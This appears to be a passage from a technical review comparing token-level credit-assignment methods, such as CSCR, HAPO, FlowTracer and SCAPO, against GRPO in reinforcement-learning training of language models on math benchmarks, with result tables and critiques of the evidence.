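Gradient methods don't generate extra text, so the large loss at equal tokens doesn't apply to them. The learned critics in the same study, which predicted the chance of success from the policy's internal state, are a closer comparison. Training with them took 23% to 24% longer. The better of two versions finished 0.7 points ahead of GRPO at equal tokens and 0.7 points behind at equal training time. GRAIL slowed training more than twice as much as the critics did, so it would need a larger advantage per update to make up for the extra time.

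Extra credit can also do harm if it is too strong, even when it points in the right direction. In a separate experiment, the update from sampled continuations agreed closely with an independent estimate of the direction that would raise accuracy, and the agreement remained high throughout. But adding this reward with a large weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 points compared with GRPO after the same number of updates, while the policy's entropy rose from 0.21 to 0.58.

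Doubling the learning rate raised GRPO's accuracy by 1.9 points on Qwen3-0.6B but lowered it by about 3 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Unequal weights can also make the overall update larger, so part of OAR-G's gains over GRPO, which were about two points, could come from larger steps. Comparing OAR-G with GRPO at several learning rates would test this.

These experiments used small models, solutions of at most 768 tokens and short training runs. Assigning credit accurately might help more in longer solutions, where a single reward covers many more decisions.

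### Less credit for sensitive tokens

*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (July 2026) seems to contradict influence weighting directly, because its method, Counterfactual Sensitivity Credit Reallocation (CSCR), gives less credit to the most sensitive tokens. CSCR keeps the rollout fixed and adds a passage to the prompt that either praises the solution extravagantly or condemns it. A token's sensitivity $s$ is the larger of the two resulting absolute changes in its log-probability.

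An input gradient measures how a token affects the answer, while CSCR measures how the prompt affects the token. A digit that decides the answer can have a sensitivity to the prompt near zero, because the calculation requires that digit regardless of what information about the solution the prompt contains, whereas the token "Wait" can be very sensitive to the prompt without affecting the answer.

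In 400 rollouts, the most sensitive tokens were mostly full stops and words such as "But", "So" and "Therefore". Digits and mathematical operators showed little sensitivity. Since influence scores often favour numbers and operators, CSCR and influence weighting may shift credit in the same direction. Nobody has reported how well the two kinds of score agree on the same rollouts.

CSCR reduces the weight of any token with a sensitivity of at least 0.05:

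$$w = 1 - 0.2\left(1 - e^{-10(s - 0.05)}\right)$$

A sensitivity of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.84, and no weight falls below 0.8. The method then rescales the weights to average 1. Only 15% to 18% of tokens passed the threshold, so rescaling raises the weights of the other tokens by less than 4%.

The gains are large for such a small change. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 47.7% across five math competitions before training, 49.0% after GRPO and 53.7% after CSCR. Qwen3-4B averaged 69.6%, 71.2% and 73.3%. The smaller model's responses also grew to about 11,500 tokens with CSCR but stayed below about 10,000 with GRPO, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning.

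CSCR's gains are weak evidence that sensitive tokens deserve less credit, because raising their weights by up to 20% also beat GRPO, though by less than slightly lowering them. Lowering them by up to 50% or 100% made training collapse. The paper suggests that these tokens, although less informative, help keep long solutions coherent. The collapse is evidence against the premise that updates to unimportant tokens are just noise.

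### Entropy, attention flow and rewording

Other cheap signals measure different things, and they often disagree about which tokens matter.

| Signal | What it measures | Tokens with high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | How much a small change to the token would affect the answer or its rating | Often numbers and operators, or tokens near either end |
| Entropy | How uncertain the policy was when it chose the token | Points where the solution could branch |
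| Attention flow | How much information passes through the token from question to answer | Punctuation, line breaks and repeated variable names |
| Drift under rewording | How much an irrelevant change to the question alters the token's probability | Connectives and words such as "wait" |

HAPO, a method by He and colleagues, strengthens the update for tokens with above-average entropy and weakens it for the others, without changing its sign. On six math benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HAPO averaged 48.6%, GRPO 43.8%, and DAPO, which gives all tokens equal credit, 47.2%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the averages were 57.0%, 53.9% and 55.1%. HAPO's advantage over DAPO was less than 2 points with both models.

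Dong and colleagues compute attention flow in a method called FlowTracer, published in June 2026. They average the attention weights in the model's middle layers and treat them as links from each token to later ones. They remove links that don't lead to the answer. If a token sends 0.6 units to a dead end and 0.2 to a step that reaches the answer, all its flow then goes to that step. The method then sends one unit of flow from the question to the answer, selects the 40% of tokens that carry the most and multiplies their credit by 1.5.

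They also compared several ways of choosing which tokens get extra credit, with all other settings fixed. The table gives average accuracy on five math benchmarks for responses of up to 1,000 or 8,000 tokens.

| Tokens with extra credit | Qwen3-4B, 1,000 | Qwen3-4B, 8,000 | Qwen3-8B, 1,000 | Qwen3-8B, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 37.1% | 44.8% | 39.4% | 50.3% |
| Random | 37.2% | 44.7% | 39.6% | 50.9% |
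| High entropy | 37.3% | 44.5% | 40.5% | 49.2% |
| Large gradient | 36.7% | 46.3% | 40.0% | 49.5% |
| High attention | 38.6% | 47.2% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| High attention flow | 39.4% | 48.6% | 43.4% | 52.5% |

Gradients did no better than random choice on average. The paper describes the signal only as first-order gradient magnitude, which could mean a gradient with respect to the weights. If the gradient was instead with respect to the input, this result is important evidence against input gradients, though the score was the gradient's norm, which was also the weaker kind of score in Grad2Reward.

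The comparison also probably contains copying errors. For Qwen3-4B, scores for another method, which selects tokens by correlation, exactly match the random row at 1,000 tokens and the entropy row at 8,000. For a Llama model, the random and entropy scores are identical on all five benchmarks.

FlowTracer's gain came mostly from punctuation and other delimiters. For Qwen3-4B with short responses, giving extra credit only to these tokens raised accuracy from 37.1% to 38.8%, about three-quarters of the full gain. CSCR also gained, although it reduces credit for many full stops. At least one of these gains must therefore come from something other than giving more credit to the tokens that deserve it. Multiplying the selected tokens' credit by 2 instead of 1.5 lowered FlowTracer's accuracy to 33.3%, below GRPO's.

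The last signal in the table comes from Pan, Fu and colleagues (September 2026), who describe a method called SCAPO in *Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization*. They changed each question in four ways that kept its answer the same: a paraphrase, small typos, an irrelevant story and an irrelevant addition. They then measured how much each change altered the probabilities of the tokens in a fixed response. The probabilities of connectives changed 2.3 times as much as those of the average token, and the probabilities of numbers only 0.37 times as much.

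SCAPO is deliberately biased against tokens that depend on irrelevant details. It lowers the advantage of tokens that are less stable than average, whether the rollout was right or wrong. A token whose stability is three standard deviations below average loses only 0.03 from an advantage that might be +1.73. But the penalty can add up over many updates because it always has the same sign, whereas the outcome credit for a word such as "So" largely cancels between right and wrong rollouts.

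Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 17.7% accuracy on five math competitions with SCAPO, compared with 12.6% with GRPO. Shuffling SCAPO's penalties within each response reduced accuracy to 13.7%. Basing the penalties on changes to the question that altered its answer reduced it to 11.7%, which suggests that penalising tokens for responding to the problem itself is harmful. These controls don't show that SCAPO has to measure each token, because a fixed penalty on connectives might work as well.

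Pan and colleagues also compared SCAPO with the span-masking method of Khandoga and colleagues, which measures influence on the answer directly. The next table shows each method's average score over eight math benchmarks. All the methods used the same training data, number of steps and rollout settings.

| Method | What it changes | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | – | 34.9% | 17.9% |
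| Span masking | More credit for influential spans | 36.3% | 18.4% |
| GSPO | Clips whole responses instead of tokens | 37.0% | 17.9% |
| SAPO | Limits updates gradually instead of clipping them | 37.4% | 21.5% |
| FIPO | Weights tokens by how much the policy changes on later tokens | 38.6% | 17.7% |
| SCAPO | Less credit for tokens that drift under rewording | 39.7% | 23.1% |

Weighting by influence gained 1.4 and 0.5 points over GRPO on the two models. SAPO, which doesn't score tokens, gained more on both. This is the closest to a fair comparison between influence and the alternatives, but it may understate what influence weighting can do. In its original form, the span-masking method tests at most ten spans per rollout, and responses in this comparison could run to 16,384 tokens. An input gradient would score every token, but Pan and colleagues didn't include a method that uses one.
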